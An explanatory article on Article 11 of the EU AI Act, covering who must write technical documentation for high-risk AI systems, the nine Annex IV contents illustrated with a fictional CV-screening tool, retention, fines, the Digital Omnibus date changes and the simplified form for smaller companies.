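# Article 11 of the EU AI Act: technical documentation for high-risk AI systems

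## The duty: who must document, when, and for whom

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for AI systems according to the harm they can do. Under Article 11, before a company markets a high-risk AI system, it must write a file, called technical documentation, showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must keep that file current. EU product safety law has for decades required similar files from makers of products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, so that inspectors can check them. The AI Act applies the same method to software, some of which ranks or scores people. The duty does not apply yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved its start to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for the rest.

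An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to check the product. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, includes software that sorts CVs for recruiters among the high-risk uses. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, analyses a similar case, in which a retailer buys a tool from a vendor to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs.

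The vendor in that case is the provider, so it must write the technical documentation. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. This applies whether or not customers pay, and whether the company is based in the EU or elsewhere. The retailer only uses the tool, so it is the deployer and does not have to write technical documentation. If the retailer built the tool for its own HR department, however, it would be the provider, because supplying a system for one's own use counts as putting it into service.

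Before selling the system, the vendor must carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether it meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (Articles 8 to 15). These cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For some systems, a notified body, an independent organisation officially designated for the work, does the assessing. Under Article 43(2), the vendor of a CV-screening tool does the assessment itself, following Annex VI, largely by examining its own technical documentation. The market surveillance authority, the national body that checks systems already on the market and can order corrections, may check the tool later. The technical documentation is then the main evidence of the assessment, because no outsider observed it.

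### The wording of Article 11(1)

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to have the documentation ready before it places the system on the market, meaning its first supply in the Union, or puts it into service. A vendor that signs its first customer in March and finishes the file in June has broken the rule, however good the file is. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before marketing from the Act, except for testing in real-world conditions. But a provider that starts the file just before launch will produce a poor one. Recital 71, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation* prints beside the article, calls for information on how developers built the system as well as how it performs, and a company that tries to reconstruct two-year-old choices about training data will mostly be guessing.

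The provider must also write the file "in such a way as to demonstrate" that the system complies with Section 2. This puts the burden of proof on the provider, so describing compliance is not enough. A vendor that says it tested the CV tool for bias, for example, would also have to set out the test data, the date, the results for women and men and for different age groups, and the limit it had fixed in advance.

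The documentation is for national competent authorities and notified bodies, who must receive the information they need to assess compliance "in a clear and comprehensive form". Clarity and comprehensiveness can conflict. An export of every ticket and commit from the vendor's repository would be comprehensive but nearly useless to an assessor, and a ten-page brochure would be clear without demonstrating compliance. Article 11 requires at least the content listed in Annex IV and lets smaller companies supply it on a simplified form, but it sets no length or layout for everyone else.

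### Five records, one of them the Article 11 file

Providers produce other records under the Act, and it is easy to take one for another.

| Record | Who produces it | Who reads it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider of the high-risk system | Authorities and notified bodies | Proof that the system meets the Section 2 requirements |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | The same provider | The deployer, here the retailer | Proper use: purpose, accuracy, known limits, human oversight |
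| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | The system, automatically, while it runs | Provider, deployer, and authorities on request | A trace of events in operation, which the provider keeps for at least six months |
| Model documentation (Article 53) | Provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model | The EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, with separate information for companies that build on the model | An account of the model, whatever systems others make from it |
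| Written assessment (Article 6(3) and (4)) | Provider that considers its Annex III system not high-risk | National authorities on request | Reasons why the high-risk rules do not apply |

A vendor that builds its CV tool on another company's language model must still write its own technical documentation, because the model maker's documentation covers the model and not the ranking of job applicants. The vendor needs information that only the model maker has, and Article 25(4) requires the two to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the vendor will get.

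A provider may conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. The provider then owes no technical documentation under Article 11, but it must document its assessment before marketing the system and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus reduced what the provider must register but kept the duty to document the assessment. Little CV software is likely to qualify for this exemption, because Article 6(3) excludes any system that profiles people, and ranking applicants by their likely fitness for a job is hard to describe as anything but profiling. A program that only converts CVs into a common layout might qualify. The Commission published draft guidelines on such borderline cases in May 2026, with practical examples, according to the Maltese data protection authority in IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines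 on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A provider that wrongly treats its system as exempt risks a correction procedure under Article 80 without having the technical documentation ready.

### A model that changes every week

Suppose the vendor retrains its model every Monday on the latest applications. Each run changes the model's parameters, so a file that describes one version is out of date within a week. Article 11 sets no interval for updates, and recital 71 adds only that they should come "appropriately throughout the lifetime" of the system. The sensible reading is that the vendor adds an entry for each release, with the version number, the period the data cover and the test results, and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. Software can produce most of that entry automatically.

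A substantial modification is expensive because the modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines it as a change after marketing that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Section 2 requirements or alters the intended purpose. Both conditions must be met, so a planned change is not substantial even if performance changes, nor is an unplanned repair to a broken button.

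Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after marketing likewise do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. It is unclear whether a vendor's Monday retraining is "continuing to learn" or whether the phrase covers only systems that adapt by themselves in operation. CERRE's example is online learning from user interactions. The answer makes little difference, since the general definition already excludes planned changes. Either way, the vendor must have written the plan down before the first sale. A usable plan would name the kind of data, the frequency of retraining, the tests every new version has to pass, the permitted range for accuracy and for differences between groups of applicants, and what happens to a version that fails.

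With such a plan in the file, the retailer's case sorts itself out roughly as follows:

- **Retraining on the latest twelve months of applications, with results inside the limits.** The vendor updates the file and carries on.
- **A retraining run that pushes the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates beyond the limit.** The vendor should hold the version back. If it releases the version anyway, it has left the territory it assessed, and a new conformity assessment is the likely consequence.
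- **A lower cut-off for the shortlist, which the retailer sets through the vendor's own interface.** No code or data change, yet the risk to applicants may. If the vendor assessed the full range of the setting beforehand, this is foreseen; if it only ever tested the default, the position is doubtful.
- **A newer language model underneath the tool.** CERRE makes the answer depend on whether the initial assessment anticipated the swap. That is a tall order for a model that did not exist at the time, though the vendor can at least fix in advance the tests that any replacement must pass.
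- **Use for internal promotions, with performance reviews and attendance data as new inputs, and a new feature that analyses applicants' videos.** This is CERRE's main scenario, and it calls the change likely to be substantial, because purpose, data and functions all shift.

In the promotions case, the retailer made the change, so under Article 25 it becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the whole Article 11 duty. Since the Omnibus, Article 25(2) expressly requires the original vendor to disclose known limitations and failure modes, give the retailer targeted access for testing, and hand over technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance.

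Slow drift is a harder problem because weekly updates can each look harmless next to the previous version and still add up to a different tool. The definition of substantial modification refers to the initial conformity assessment, so the vendor should compare every version with the one it originally assessed. The Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE's paper appeared in June 2026. For now, the closest official guidance is the Commission's 2022 "Blue Guide" to EU product rules. According to CERRE's summary, the guide allows software updates to count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, and even after a substantial modification, the provider need not repeat tests or rewrite documentation for the parts the change did not affect.

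### Ten years in the drawer, and who may open it

Article 18, reprinted in the Spanish AI supervisory agency's guide to technical documentation (AESIA, 2025), requires the provider to keep the file available to the authorities until ten years after it placed the system on the market or put it into service. The provider must keep for the same period the documents on its quality management system, any decisions by notified bodies, and the EU declaration of conformity, its formal statement that the system meets the Act's requirements. Each member state must set rules for what happens to the documents if the provider goes bankrupt or closes within the ten years.

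Article 18 does not address superseded versions of the file, which is a practical gap for a tool that changes weekly. An authority investigating a rejection from March 2029 needs to know how the tool worked then, and the current file may no longer show it. A vendor that overwrites the old text instead of keeping dated versions complies with the letter of "up to date" but may be unable to defend itself.

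Article 21 requires the provider to give the documentation to a competent authority on a reasoned request, in an official EU language that the authority can easily understand. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access, where relevant and necessary for their tasks, to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, if appropriate through a remote connection. An authority can access source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess conformity with Section 2, and has exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. Good documentation therefore makes it less likely that the provider will have to disclose its code. The authority must keep everything it obtains confidential.

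Under the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as a national equality body investigating discrimination in hiring, must request documentation through the market surveillance authority. The authority must grant access and, where necessary, obtain the documentation from the provider or deployer without undue delay. Under the Act's 2024 wording, which the European Commission's *Article 77* still shows, these bodies could request documentation themselves and had only to inform the authority. The change spares providers parallel requests but makes the equality body depend on how quickly the authority acts. It does not affect any power such a body has under other laws to ask a company directly.

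The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has exclusive competence to supervise the CV tool if the same company, or companies in the same group, develop both the tool and the general-purpose model it is built on. Rejected applicants have no right under Article 11 to see the file, but they can complain to the market surveillance authority. It accepts complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement, according to the Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

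### Missing files and fines

An authority can act against a provider that cannot produce the technical documentation without proving that the system is dangerous. The European Commission's *Article 83* lists unavailable technical documentation as a case of formal non-compliance, alongside a missing CE marking (the label by which a provider declares conformity). The authority must order the provider to fix the problem and may set a deadline. If the provider does not comply, the authority must restrict or prohibit sales of the system, or have it recalled or withdrawn.

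Article 83 covers a declaration of conformity that is missing or that the provider drew up incorrectly, but it covers technical documentation only when it is unavailable. A thin or misleading file therefore does not obviously fall under Article 83, though it still breaches Article 11, which is punishable by a fine.

A provider that breaches Article 11 can be fined through Article 16. Article 99(4), which sets the penalties for most breaches, does not mention Article 11, but it covers providers' obligations under Article 16. These include ensuring that a high-risk system complies with the Section 2 requirements, Article 11 among them, and retaining the file. The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of EUR 2 billion could be fined up to EUR 60 million. Supplying authorities with incorrect, incomplete or misleading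 information in reply to a request carries a separate maximum of EUR 7.5 million or 1%. Member states write the detailed rules and may also provide for warnings and non-monetary measures.

For micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures, not the higher. An SME vendor with a turnover of EUR 40 million can be fined at most EUR 1.2 million for a missing file, compared with EUR 15 million under the ordinary rule. The Omnibus extended this treatment to small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs), companies that have outgrown the SME definition, for both kinds of fine described here.

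### When the duty begins

The original Act would have applied Article 11 to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended those dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the CV tool, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of Annex I. The Commission had proposed the law on 19 November 2025, with a start date that depended on the availability of standards and guidance. Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates and reached political agreement in May 2026. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for Annex III systems.

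The European Union attributes the delay, in recital 40, to late standards, common specifications and guidance, and to member states that had been slow to set up their authorities. The standards matter for Article 11 because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, while a provider without one has to justify its compliance point by point. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, they had by then published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

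Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system marketed before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the Omnibus adds that this test applies to the type and model, not to each unit. If the vendor lawfully supplied one unit of its CV tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without technical documentation as long as the design stays the same. This gives vendors an incentive to release products just before that date.

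It is less certain how much the exemption helps the vendor with the Monday retraining. Recital 39 refers in one place to a design that "remains unchanged" and in another to "any significant change", which are different thresholds. Recital 177 of the 2024 Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, but a substantial modification is judged against the system's initial conformity assessment, which an exempt tool never had. A prudent vendor would therefore record the state of its tool on the cut-off date to be able to show later how little has changed.

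The exemption is temporary for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. If the vendor designed its tool for public employment offices, the vendor and the offices that use it must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

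## What the documentation must contain

Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation in nine points. The provider covers them "as applicable to the relevant AI system", so the vendor of the CV-screening tool can skip the photographs required when an AI system is part of a physical product. AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, went through the list line by line in its December 2025 guide, which it wrote with companies in a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial programme). The guide has no legal force.

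The entries below for the CV tool, including all figures, are fictional. In this example, the vendor uses another company's language model to extract skills and experience from each CV, and trains its own scoring model to rank the applicants.

### The nine points, filled in for the CV tool

Point 1 is a general description of the system. It covers the intended purpose, the provider's name, the version and its relation to earlier ones, the hardware and software involved, the forms in which the provider sells the system, the user interface and the instructions for use. Most of this supports Article 13, on information for deployers. The intended purpose deserves the most care, because the provider has to justify its data, tests and risk analysis against it. The vendor might write: "Version 3.3 ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs in Germany, France and Poland. Customers must not use it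 for managerial posts, promotions or dismissals." An assessor could not test a system against a purpose as vague as "supports HR decisions". AESIA also asks for the developers' qualifications under this point, which Annex IV does not require.

Point 2, on development, takes up the most space. The provider has to describe:

- its methods, including any pre-trained systems from third parties and how it modified them
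- the logic, assumptions and trade-offs of the design
- the architecture and the computing resources
- the data, with their origin, selection, labelling and cleaning
- the human oversight that the system needs
- changes planned in advance
- validation and testing, with dated and signed reports
- cybersecurity measures

These entries support Article 10 on data, Article 14 on human oversight and Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. On its data, the vendor might write:

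> Six retail chains supplied 412,000 job applications under contract, covering January 2024 to June 2027. The label records whether a recruiter invited the applicant to interview. We removed names, photographs and 9,000 duplicates, and keep sex and age in a separate file for testing only. Applicants aged 55 and over make up 4% of the data.

The label is the main weakness, because a model that learns from recruiters' invitations also learns their prejudices. The vendor must document assumptions such as treating an invitation as a sign that a candidate is suitable. It must also document trade-offs. In AESIA's example, the provider of a system for granting public aid accepts slightly more wrongful grants so that fewer families lose aid by mistake. The CV vendor could similarly accept longer shortlists to miss fewer suitable people.

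The plan for the weekly retraining belongs under "changes planned in advance". AESIA's guidance is unreliable on this item because it applies the item to updates in general. Its worked example is a speed improvement that an insurer and a bank requested after the system was in use. A vendor that followed the example would record each update carefully but might still have no advance plan, and only an advance plan keeps retraining from counting as a substantial modification.

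Point 3 covers the system in operation: its capabilities and limits, its accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk, human oversight measures and the input data it expects. It supports Articles 13, 14 and 15, and part of Article 9 on risk management. Suppose two recruiters assessed 6,000 test applications and judged 2,600 of the applicants suitable. The vendor counts an error each time the tool left a suitable applicant off the shortlist. It decided beforehand that no group's error rate may exceed the overall rate by more than 4 percentage points.

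| Group | Suitable applicants | Missed by version 3.2 | Missed by version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,400 | 112 (8.0%) | 115 (8.2%) |
| Men | 1,200 | 108 (9.0%) | 109 (9.1%) |
| Under 55 | 2,450 | 196 (8.0%) | 207 (8.4%) |
| 55 and over | 150 | 24 (16.0%) | 17 (11.3%) |
| All | 2,600 | 220 (8.5%) | 224 (8.6%) |

Version 3.2 exceeded the limit for older applicants, so the vendor never sold it.

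The entry on human oversight could read: "Recruiters see the CV passages that most affected each score. The tool does not reject anyone. Before closing a vacancy, the recruiter must open ten randomly chosen CVs from below the cut-off and can move any of them up." AESIA would add typical failures and their causes, and advice on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion.

Point 4 requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics suit the system, which supports compliance with Article 15. The vendor counted the suitable applicants its tool missed because overall accuracy would make the tool look better than it was. The recruiters judged 3,400 of the 6,000 applicants unsuitable, so a tool that rejected everyone would be right 57% of the time.

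Under point 5, the vendor describes the risk management system that Article 9 requires. One entry could cover the risk that career breaks lower the scores of parents and carers. It would give the countermeasure (the scoring model ignores gaps of up to three years), the remaining risk and the name of the manager who accepted it.

Point 6 requires a record of relevant changes over the system's life. An assessor needs this record to tell which version the other evidence belongs to, though it supports no single article. For the change in the table, the vendor might write: "Version 3.3, 4 October 2027. Reason: error rate for applicants aged 55 and over above the limit. Cause: scores fell with the years since an applicant's last training course. Change: we removed that input and retrained. Sections revised: 1, 2, 3 and 5." The list of revised sections follows AESIA's advice that every change record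 should name the parts of the file that the change affects.

Point 7 requires a list of the harmonised standards that the provider applied. A provider that applied none must describe in detail how it met the Section 2 requirements and list any other standards it used. Point 7 is also the natural place to cover the automatic logs that Article 12 requires, since no point of Annex IV mentions them, although AESIA puts the storage of logs under point 9.

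Point 8 requires a copy of the EU declaration of conformity. Point 9 covers monitoring after the sale, including the plan that Article 72 requires. The results of monitoring feed into risk management under Article 9, although monitoring is not itself a Section 2 requirement. The vendor might promise to compare shortlisting rates by sex and age each month, and to have recruiters reassess a sample of 200 applications each quarter. The Commission was originally to impose a template for the plan, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the vendor's duty begins.

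### The declaration of conformity

Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include a copy of the EU declaration of conformity. The vendor can sign that declaration only after the conformity assessment, which consists largely of examining the documentation. On a strict reading of Annex IV, the documentation is therefore still incomplete when the vendor has to assess it.

Article 11 requires the file to be ready when the vendor places the tool on the market, not when the assessment starts. The vendor can therefore write the rest of the file, carry out the assessment, sign the declaration and add a copy of it to the file before selling the tool. AESIA recommends the same order. The vendor should not edit the rest of the file between assessment and signature, because the declaration would then cover text that nobody had assessed. A locked, dated copy of the assessed version can show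 that the text did not change.

Annex V requires the declaration for a CV tool to state that the system complies with EU data protection law, but AESIA's list of the declaration's required contents omits this statement.

### What only the model maker knows

The vendor can fully describe its own scoring model, but not the language model it is built on. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers in Pisa and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examines this situation. The Act requires makers of general-purpose models to prepare two sets of information. The fuller set, in Annex XI, covers the training process and the reasons for key design choices, and goes only to the AI Office and national authorities. Companies that build on the model get the shorter set in Annex XII, a high-level account of the model,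 its development and the origin of its data. Much of what the vendor needs for point 2 is therefore in a document it has no right to see. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models largely keeps the same division.

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with the supplier, which offers a way round this. The Omnibus explicitly added AI models to the supplies this rule covers. It also set the same maximum fine for breaching Article 25(2) or (4) as for a missing file, so a model maker that refuses any agreement now risks a fine, as does a vendor that goes ahead without one.

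The rule has limits. It refers to "necessary" information without listing it, and model makers can invoke trade secrets and usually have far more bargaining power than their customers. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms, but it had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, so a vendor that uses a free program to read PDF files has to document it from public information and its own tests. The exemption does not cover free general-purpose models, though a vendor that downloads one may struggle to find anyone to sign a contract with.

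Where information is missing, the vendor can test the model from outside. Punzi and colleagues suggest submitting varied applicant profiles and comparing the scores, or removing one attribute at a time from a CV. These tests can show that a feature changes the score, but not why. The vendor should also record what it asked the supplier for and what it received. If the documentation still does not demonstrate compliance, the vendor should use a different model, since the Act does not excuse a gap because a supplier failed to provide information.

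Article 25(2) required the CV vendor to help the retailer in the promotions case. The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The CV vendor cannot use this exemption because its tool is already high-risk, but the maker of an office chatbot can, by including one sentence in its terms. A company that turns the chatbot into a CV screener anyway might still invoke Article 25(4), which has no such exemption, but it would need a written agreement with the chatbot's maker, which has already ruled out that use.

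### No pass mark

Annex IV requires the vendor to report its error rates but sets no maximum for them. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", also without giving a figure. The vendor chose the limit of 4 percentage points itself, and a competitor could choose 10 and still complete the same nine items in Annex IV.

Even the vendor's pass is uncertain, because the test included only 150 suitable older applicants. The 17 misses among them are compatible with a true error rate anywhere between about 7% and 17%, and the limit is 12.6%. Annex IV does not expressly require the vendor to report that range. AESIA recommends giving confidence intervals to the people who oversee the system and lists six measures of discrimination, but it does not say how large a difference is too large.

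Harmonised standards should eventually supply some of the missing detail. So far there is one, EN 18286:2026, whose reference the Commission announced in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. It covers the quality management system under Article 17, which lies outside Section 2. A vendor that applies it can list it under point 7, but probably still has to describe its other solutions. Annex IV requires that description only where the provider applied no harmonised standards, but Article 11(1) requires the file to demonstrate compliance with Section 2, which it would not do without the description. International standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management can help fill the gap, but they carry no presumption of compliance.

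Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission for more openness in how the bodies developing the European AI standards work, according to the European Ombudsman's notice of 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). This matters to vendors that want to know what accuracy reporting will look like in 2028.

Article 96 also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25. These would be the most relevant to the meaning of "clear and comprehensive", but the article sets no date for them, and guidance was already late when the Omnibus passed.

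Under Article 11(3), the Commission can amend the list in Annex IV by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, where technical progress makes this necessary for the file to contain all the information an assessor needs. This power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either of them can also revoke the power, or block an individual act within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

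The Commission appears not to have used its power to amend Annex IV yet. The Omnibus changed Annexes I and VIII and added an Annex XIV, but did not change Annex IV. A delegated act could, for instance, require a margin of error with every error rate. It probably could not set a maximum error rate, because Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, and the accuracy requirement is in Article 15.

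### Templates, questions and a benchmark

Nobody has yet shown that a particular way of filling in Annex IV leads to a successful assessment. AESIA's sandbox could not test this because, while it ran, there were no notified bodies and the formal conformity procedure was not available. Participants instead assessed themselves against AESIA's guides.

*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides free templates for documenting data, models and applications. Each group of employees documents its own part and refers to the rest. Finished versions are never changed, so a reader can reconstruct the state of the system at any date. The CV vendor could have one group document the job-application data, another the scoring model and a third the recruiters' interface.

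Lucaj and colleagues filled in the templates for three real cases. The first was a dataset of customers' skin tones, most of them light. The second was a model that traces people's outlines in photographs and performed measurably worse for some body shapes. In both cases, later developers can learn of the weakness from the documentation before they build on the component. The third was a high-risk system that monitors building sites for unsafe behaviour.

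The team also interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers. The 13 from outside law were largely unaware of what the Act requires them to document, and seven participants feared that the templates would overwhelm specialists. Two developers did not see why they should record hyperparameters, the settings that govern training. The interviews are evidence about usability, and no assessor judged the results. The templates also let companies withhold their fine-tuning strategies (how they trained an existing model further) as trade secrets. This is risky for an Annex IV file because point 2 requires an account of how the provider modified a third party's model. The authorities have to keep that account confidential anyway.

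Punzi and colleagues went into more detail for recruitment, breaking Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV down into 94 checklist items and 488 questions, with examples of evidence. One question is which features of a candidate the developers assume predict job performance. Suitable evidence would include the instructions they give the language model and tests that remove parts of the CV. If a vendor cannot answer, its system's design is incomplete, as well as its documentation.

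The questions are written for a language model that the vendor uses as supplied, without further training, so those on data selection concentrate on test data. The CV vendor would also have to apply the data questions to its 412,000 training applications. It would need to update the questions that cite Article 10(5) on sensitive data, because the Omnibus moved that provision to a new Article 4a. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested the questions with users, and answering all 488 does not prove that the answers are adequate.

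*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a reader can recognise compliance from a file. Real documentation is mostly confidential, so the researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems, 15 of them for hiring. Each excerpt dealt with one of Articles 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15, and the researchers steered two-thirds of them towards violations. Three people with legal training, from a team of six, rated each excerpt from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant).

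The raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Two gave a credit-scoring excerpt a 5 and the third gave it a 1. Part of the spread came from one habitually strict rater and one habitually lenient one, and alpha rises to 0.786 when both are excluded. The CV vendor's file could therefore satisfy one assessor and fail with another, at least until standards and court rulings narrow the range of judgments.

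Ten language models from 2024 and 2025, since superseded, rated the same 120 excerpts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median on all but 7. The weakest, o3 mini, was more lenient than the median on 54% of them. A vendor could reasonably use a current model to look for gaps before an assessor does, though, as Marino and colleagues warn, it could also use one to polish the wording until the file passes.

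The experiment could not detect false statements, because the excerpts did not describe real systems. People and models judged whether each description would comply if it were true. For the CV tool, a market surveillance authority can also check whether the description is true, because it can demand the 6,000 test applications and count the missed applicants itself.

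## The simplified form for smaller companies

Article 11(1) lets smaller companies supply the Annex IV information "in a simplified manner", on a form the Commission must create. *EU AI Act*, an unofficial copy of the article, shows that the 2024 Act gave this right to all SMEs, including start-ups. However, the Act required the Commission to design the form for small and microenterprises. A medium-sized vendor with 200 employees could therefore simplify its documentation, but only on a form meant for companies with fewer than 50 employees.

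The Digital Omnibus removed this mismatch in July 2026. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, SMEs, including start-ups, and SMCs may all simplify their technical documentation, and the form must suit the needs of all these companies. This makes the form harder to design, because a form with enough fields for a company of 700 people may be too burdensome for a company of five.

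### Who counts as small

The Act takes its definitions of SME and SMC from two Commission recommendations. Under Recommendation 2003/361/EC, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most EUR 50 million or a balance sheet total of at most EUR 43 million. Within that group, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet total of at most EUR 10 million, and a microenterprise has fewer than 10 staff and a turnover or balance sheet total of at most EUR 2 million. Under Recommendation (EU) 2025/1099, an SMC is a company that is not an SME, has fewer than 750 staff, and has either a turnover of at most EUR 150 million or a balance sheet total of at most EUR 129 million.

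The three vendors below are fictional, and each sells a CV-screening tool.

| Vendor | Staff | Turnover | Balance sheet total | Category | 2024 wording | Current wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 45 | EUR 6 million | EUR 11 million | Small enterprise | May simplify | May simplify |
| Rotterdam | 420 | EUR 160 million | EUR 95 million | SMC | Full documentation | May simplify |
| Kraków | 60, in a group of 5,000 | EUR 8 million | EUR 5 million | Too large | Full documentation | Full documentation |

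The Rotterdam vendor exceeds the turnover ceiling but qualifies on its balance sheet. Wired-Gov's short summary, *EU simplification agenda*, gives the limits as 750 people and EUR 150 million in turnover, which would wrongly exclude this vendor.

A large group owns 80% of the Kraków vendor, which otherwise looks like the smallest company after Lyon. A company must add its majority owner's staff and finances to its own. The vendor has only a weak argument that these rules on groups do not apply. The Act's definitions refer only to the provisions that contain the ceilings, but the rules on groups determine how a company counts its staff against those ceilings.

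The Act mentions start-ups only as a kind of SME, so a start-up with 900 employees, which is too large to be an SME, has to write full documentation.

A growing company loses its SME status only after exceeding a ceiling for two financial years in a row, and it may then qualify as an SMC. Article 11 has no rule for what happens to a file on the simplified form once the provider outgrows the SMC category too. Since the file must be kept up to date, a cautious provider would switch to full documentation with its next release.

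### Fewer elements, or less about each

The Act does not define "in a simplified manner". The phrase could mean that a smaller company may leave out some of the Annex IV elements, or that it must cover all of them but in less detail.

A smaller company could argue from the order of the sentences in Article 11(1) that it may leave out some Annex IV elements. The article requires the file to contain these elements "at a minimum" and immediately afterwards allows smaller companies to simplify, which looks like an exception to the minimum. If they still had to include every element, the right to simplify would add little, because Article 11 sets no length and even a large company may write concisely. Courts tend to avoid interpretations that leave a provision without effect.

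The wording suggests that the simplified form can ask for less detail but must keep every element of Annex IV. Smaller companies may "provide the elements" of the documentation "in a simplified manner", and a later sentence still calls the information "required". Article 63, which also uses "in a simplified manner" for quality management, adds that simplification must not affect the level of protection or the need to comply with the requirements for high-risk systems. If the form could drop elements, the Commission could shorten Annex IV for thousands of companies without a delegated act, and so without giving Parliament or the Council a say.

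It is therefore better to interpret the simplified form as requiring less detail on each point, rather than fewer points, and this interpretation can save companies more work. Suppose the Lyon vendor would spend 90 hours writing its file, ten on each of the nine points. A form that dropped two points would save 20 hours, while one that kept all nine but halved the text would save 45.

Under either version, the vendor would still have to do most of the work that its documentation describes. If the form left out point 4, the vendor would no longer have to explain why it chose to count the suitable applicants its tool missed. But it would still have to choose a sensible measure and run the tests, because Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy from providers of every size.

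### Still no form in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have published neither the form nor a draft. Its page on Article 11 repeats the duty to create a form but doesn't link to one. A list of planned guidance, reposted by the Cypriot organisation EOC in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes a voluntary template for monitoring and guidelines on simplified quality management, but apparently no documentation form. The Commission consults publicly on such documents. For example, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invited comments on a questionnaire for certain deployers of high-risk systems. A draft of the documentation form would probably have been announced in the same way.

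The Omnibus sets no deadline for the form, although it sets one for the monitoring template.

Until the Commission publishes the form, a company cannot safely substitute a short version of its own, because a company that opts to simplify "shall use the form". The Lyon vendor could argue that the Commission's lateness should not deprive it of a right that the Act grants, but it would have to make that argument to an authority that can stop its sales. If there is still no form when the duty begins in December 2027, the vendor's safe choices are to write ordinary documentation or to postpone the launch.

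Ordinary documentation can still be concise, as long as it covers every applicable element and demonstrates compliance. The vendor could arrange it under the nine points of Annex IV and keep the test reports separate, so that most of it would fit into the form later. The vendor should not put off collecting evidence, because even if the form allows a shorter description of a test, the results must have been recorded.

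### A start-up that tried

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) studies a company in roughly this position. The start-up makes AI software that supports training and work in industry, and employs about ten people in development and related roles. None of its products is high-risk, but its managers decided to prepare in case later ones are. Jarvers was both a researcher and the company's AI governance officer.

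In November 2025, eight employees spent 90 minutes on 14 requirements that the researchers had extracted from the Act. They placed each one on a chart of impact against effort. They put technical documentation in the low-impact, high-effort corner, labelled "Money Pit", along with risk management and data governance.

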